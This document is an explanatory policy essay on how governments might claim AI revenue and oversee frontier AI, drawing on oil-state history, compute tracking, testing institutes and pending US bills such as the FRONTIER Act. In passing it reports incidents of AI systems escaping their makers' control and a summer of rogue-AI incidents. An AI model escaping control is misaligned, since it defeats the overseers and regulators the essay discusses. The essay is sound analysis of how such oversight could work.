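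Sanders hopes for the opposite, because his commission could use its votes to slow AI development. Much would depend on who appointed the commissioners. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that placing government directors with the same goals on the boards of competing companies could reduce competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

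Taxes create a milder version of the same conflict, because a finance ministry that collects 14.5 per cent of AI profits also wants those profits to grow. But a tax does not put officials on company boards, and the government can tax every company without valuing any of them. Governments that take shares could reduce the conflict by keeping the fund that holds them separate from the regulator, as Norway does with its oil industry, though this separation has worked best where institutions were already strong.

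### What to do early

Experience with oil and other minerals gives the most support to securing a legal claim early. Norway and Botswana secured theirs before large revenue arrived, when few people had much to lose. But Venezuela also owned its minerals early and still managed its oil revenue badly, so an early claim may bring money to the state without ensuring that the state uses it well.

Collecting information is the easiest part of establishing a public claim on the gains from AI. A little-noticed section of Sanders's bill would require businesses that buy large amounts of AI services or equipment to tell the tax authorities what they bought and from whom. Congress could pass this section without taking shares in any company. Importing countries could add rules for taxing licence fees paid abroad. For companies that are already very profitable, such as Nvidia, it is too late to claim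 shares at little cost to existing owners.

The case for fixing a savings rule early is weak, because Norway's late law lasted while Chad's early one did not, and AI revenue is even harder to predict than oil revenue. Setting a limit on government debt in advance would be more useful, since it also covers borrowing against expected revenue.

The oil evidence doesn't show that governments need to start paying citizens early. Alaska paid its first dividend only after its fund had money. Even popular payments can be cut. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's own bill. If AI puts many people out of work quickly, governments may have to support them before AI brings in much revenue. But that is a reason to have a good welfare system funded by ordinary taxes, not to promise a share of profits that may never come.

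In Norway, the think tank Langsikt has proposed ten AI commandments, a name that recalls the ten oil commandments of 1971. The oil commandments were broad principles that later laws could fill in, which suits a windfall of unpredictable size. But Norway could control its oil because the oil was under its own seabed, whereas the leading AI companies are abroad. Norway's main claim on their profits is the shares that its oil fund has bought at market prices. They give Norway part of the gains without taking anything from existing owners, but only a country that has already saved a windfall can afford to buy so many.

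## Early rules for compute and AI oversight

To control AI through compute (the chips and data centres it uses), governments need information that few of them collect. Company accounts, which a tax office can work from, don't contain it.

### Finding chips and checking what they do

A government can tax compute once it knows where the chips are and who owns them. This is easiest at a border. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips that enter the country on their way to foreign buyers. To allocate or restrict compute, officials also need to know who is using the chips and for what, and they need a way to check what the users tell them.

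Oil is easier to monitor than compute because wells stay in place and inspectors can meter them. People can move chips by lorry, and someone in Lagos can rent one in Oslo without either government knowing.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A top chip of 2023 managed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 of them 29 days. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. If the company claimed to have run only a few small experiments that month, officials could tell from its electricity bill that the claim was false. But the bill would be much the same if the company had used the chips to answer customers' questions, so officials would need logs from the chips or the right to inspect the site to tell training from ordinary use.

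Smaller shipments are much harder to follow. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. One possible check on a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that does this, but its customers can choose not to use it.

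Existing law gives governments only part of this information:

| | Where the chips are | Who uses them | What they train |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licences name foreign buyers; no national register | No general duty on cloud companies to report customers | No federal duty to report |
| European Union | Yearly energy reports from data centres above 500 kilowatts | No general duty | Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ calculations |
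| Britain | Ministers can review takeovers of data infrastructure | No general duty | Voluntary disclosure |

The European energy reports cover any site with more than about 350 top chips, but they don't list the site's customers. The United States briefly had better information. In 2023 an order from President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report large clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025. Congress had never voted for the order, and like Guyana's first savings law, it did not outlast the government that wrote it. A later president could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

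A government can also buy its own chips. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 of them. At the speed assumed above, they would need about a year and a half for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. That is far too slow to compete with the leading companies, but the machine is powerful enough for universities and government testers to study existing models without asking a company for computing time.

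### Data centres on home soil

Many governments are trying to gain control over AI by hosting data centres. Nvidia sells "sovereign AI", which it defines as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and it works with more than ten governments. OpenAI has announced data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares such deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry.

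Foreign oil companies tended to use local names. The Iraq Petroleum Company was foreign-owned, and a historian quoted by Yew and colleagues writes that the only Iraqi thing about it was the location of the oil. Similarly, Amazon and Microsoft now sell European "sovereign clouds", which keep data inside the EU but leave American companies in control of the service. American law can require those companies to give data to the US government. They can also cut customers off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

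In the 1970s new agreements gave oil states more formal authority, but many still could not examine what the companies were doing. Local workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's training programmes, which have reached more than 100,000 developers in India. Commercial use of Nvidia's model-building software requires a licence, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a country with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year on top of the cost of the chips.

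The paper relies on history and on what companies have published about their products. It does not measure what host countries have gained or lost, so it explains how dependence could arise but not how common it is. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies come to sell one.

A host government has a weaker position with a data centre than with an oil well. A nationalised well kept producing oil that the whole world wanted. The chips in a nationalised data centre would be outdated within a few years, and the government would need the same suppliers for new chips, software updates and probably the best models. Still, the company cannot move a building it has spent billions on. The host controls the land, the electricity and the permits, so it can tax the site, inspect it and demand records of who uses it, but these powers give it very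 little control over the models.

Whether a government can use even that control depends on its officials, as it did when Norway dealt with foreign oil companies. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge a deal transfers. Saudi Aramco, for example, scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries. An AI version might test whether local engineers can host and modify a model without the supplier's tools.

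Governments should ask for access to a data centre's computing power before construction, while the company still needs a permit. In its Norway announcement, OpenAI said that it and its partners will work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access. A permit could make this an obligation and set a date for renegotiating it, much as Botswana's first diamond contract did.

### The bodies that test AI models

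Three public bodies do most of the official testing and supervision of advanced AI in the United States and Europe.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million at the start |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent director | Over 125 in 2025 |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | The Commission can demand it for models on the EU market |
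| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

Ministers set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 without passing a law, and it survived a change of government the following year. It has money and expertise but depends on companies' cooperation.

The American centre has neither the money nor the powers. Its annual budget is about what Alphabet invested every half-hour in the third quarter. The government recently renamed it from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said the White House had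 asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and security, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the latest of several on AI and cybersecurity. It tells security agencies to set a classified threshold for a model's hacking ability. The government then asks developers of models above the threshold for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers may refuse, and the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims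 any authority to create a licensing system. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers were due to start in August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due that month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The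 proposal did not delay the duties on the largest models.

### What Congress is considering

The main American bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties increase with a company's size.

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duty |
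|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on new models and serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed evaluator judge whether the plan is good enough |

The evaluators must be independent of the AI industry, and the government can revoke their licences, for instance if new technology makes their methods obsolete. A plan is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through specified causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and a loss of control. Taken literally, the test would allow a model with $100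 billion of expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The people harmed might not be those who benefited.

The revenue thresholds are a weakness because a model can be dangerous even if it is never sold. A company has to pass both tests in the table to move up a tier, so one that spent $20 billion developing powerful models and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a safety plan nor an audit.

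The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal company use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write most of the regulations within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, objects that the July text creates this position in a single line, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for the existing centre, ten times what it gets now, and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. The sponsors have since released a revised outline with an Office of AI Security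 in the Commerce Department (Faisal, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, 2026). In June the House science committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte that would put the existing centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the main differences:

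- Evaluators would certify themselves, so companies could choose the least demanding one.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.
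- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because some of the company's ideas are too new to put into legal language. He also said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

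None of this is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse. The next Congress may want stricter rules, but Londono notes that they would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance for a modest law.

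### Oversight has an earlier deadline than revenue

In Wiens's theory, limits on a ruler must be built before the state comes to depend on resource money. For AI safety, the deadline is when a model can first do serious harm. That may come well before anyone sells the model, because someone can steal it, its developer can lose control of it, or the developer's staff can misuse it.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until June, releases it to selected partners on 1 July and reports its first taxable profit the following year. A tax law passed in December would be in time for the profit, but a testing law passed then would come eleven months after training ended. Under Trump's order, the government would get access no earlier than the start of June, after five months of internal use.

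ABC News reports that in September 2026, after alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI and Anthropic were then still struggling to make a profit.

Late rules also do more harm in safety than in taxation. Norway and Alaska overspent at first, but both could learn from the mistake and save later revenue. A government that taxes AI five years late loses five years of revenue. Some safety mistakes cannot be corrected afterward. If a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the government cannot recall every copy later, and nobody can reverse the deaths if someone uses the model to start an epidemic.

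### Acting early or waiting for information

The argument for early rules is that, over time, companies have more to lose and resist regulation more, while governments lose influence over them. The World Bank similarly lost influence over Chad once the pipeline was built. AI companies now need building permits, electricity and public contracts, but in ten years ministries and hospitals may be unable to function without these companies. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in July that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

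Events since then suggest that a government's influence doesn't simply decline. Hashim argues that a summer of incidents with rogue AI made strict rules easier to pass than they had been when Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill. Alaskans similarly voted to protect their oil money only after seeing politicians spend some of it. Waiting can therefore produce a stronger law, provided the incident that changes people's minds is small.

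The best-known argument about when to control a technology comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The EU's AI Act illustrates the information problem. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on those models, which the Act would have lacked if it had passed earlier.

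Compute thresholds can also go out of date. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2026 would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 2027 and 0.75 × 10²⁶ in 2028. It would then fall outside the FRONTIER Act, though it would be just as dangerous. If companies train a growing number of harmless models above the threshold, officials will waste time on those.

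Collingridge concluded that when people cannot predict what a technology will do, they should favour decisions that are easy to correct. That rules out waiting as a general policy, because dependence on AI is hard to reverse. It also rules out detailed laws that are hard to amend, such as Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws and deny the Commerce Department the power to write new standards. Only Congress could then respond if the rules proved too weak.

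### Rules that can change with the evidence

#### Expertise before detailed rules

Governments could begin by hiring people who understand AI and giving them money, computing power and access to models. Collingridge's dilemma arises partly from a lack of information, which these people can help fill. Their work is useful whichever rules a government later adopts, and if AI turns out to be less dangerous than expected, the country will have lost only the money spent on some salaries.

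The evidence from oil supports building competent oversight offices early more than it supports any particular safety law. Oil states differ most clearly in tax collection, which depends on competent offices, and those of the 1970s gained little from better contracts that they could not monitor. But Norway had most of a decade between finding oil and receiving large revenue in which to build its licensing office. AI regulators may have much less time, and the American centre has been losing staff.

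Expertise is also little use if politicians can ignore experts or hide their findings. The committees that watched over oil money in Chad and Ghana knew what was going wrong but could not stop it. An AI testing body would be harder to silence if a law fixed its director's term, guaranteed its budget for several years and required it to publish its results, leaving out any secrets. Britain's institute also lacks such protection, so it needs ministers' continuing support to maintain its good record.

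#### Duties that start at a measured capability

Under a *capability trigger*, a rule takes effect when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Parliament can pass the rule early without guessing when models will become that capable. If no model ever reaches the threshold, companies pay for little beyond the tests.

Trump's order already uses hacking ability to determine which models it covers, but compliance is voluntary and the threshold is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the evaluations, because these centres do not depend on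 AI companies for money. Norway separates oil policy from oil regulation for similar reasons.

Rules that take effect at a set trigger suit an unpredictable windfall, as the renegotiation clause in Botswana's diamond contract did. But a government or company that dislikes such a rule can leave it in place and tamper with the measurement it depends on. Ghana's governments followed their savings law while setting a low cap on one of the funds the law created. An AI company could test a model without the tools that make it most capable, or put off testing until the model is ready to sell.

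Compute can help with this problem because officials can often estimate the size of a training run before it ends, while they can measure a capability only once there is a model to test. A law could use compute to decide which companies must allow testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to this. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do. But most of the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it gives officials less control over a model that a company does not release.

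#### Review dates

The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review the rules for safety plans every year and the compute and spending thresholds every two years. They may only raise the thresholds, so a review could release companies from the law but could not extend it to smaller models that had become dangerous. The Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

Officials can use a review to correct a bad rule, but opponents can also use it to remove a rule that works. Norway used a review to tighten its limit on oil spending in 2017, while Guyana's parliament loosened its limits twice in three years. The oil laws that lasted had support from more than one party, so lawmakers might require some opposition votes to weaken an AI law but only a simple majority to strengthen it. An ordinary American law cannot bind a later Congress this way, but it could keep the old rules in force until Congress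 agrees on new ones. If the law instead expired after five years, companies would have a reason to block its replacement.

#### Limits on the regulator

A regulator with wide powers needs limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single member of the president's cabinet could suspend a company's most valuable product. Hashim attributes Anthropic's insistence on a court order partly to the company having been targeted by a "capricious" executive branch. The concern is reasonable, and research on oil gives some support for checks on rulers, but a court that starts with no information may take too long to stop a model that is already causing harm.

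A law could let the government suspend a model for, say, two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The judge would have to weigh both the danger of the model and the harm from suspending it. Timor-Leste's Court of Appeal enforced the country's oil law in 2008 with much less experience and money than an American federal court has.

Legislatures can also strengthen their own checks without first agreeing on what makes a model safe. Faisal reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a select committee on AI that could demand companies' messages and financial records and question their executives under oath. It could investigate a company that concealed an accident or an official who ignored a warning, without needing a threshold for compute or capability. But a Senate majority could leave the committee's powers unused, as Venezuela's elected congress left the president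 in control of most oil spending.
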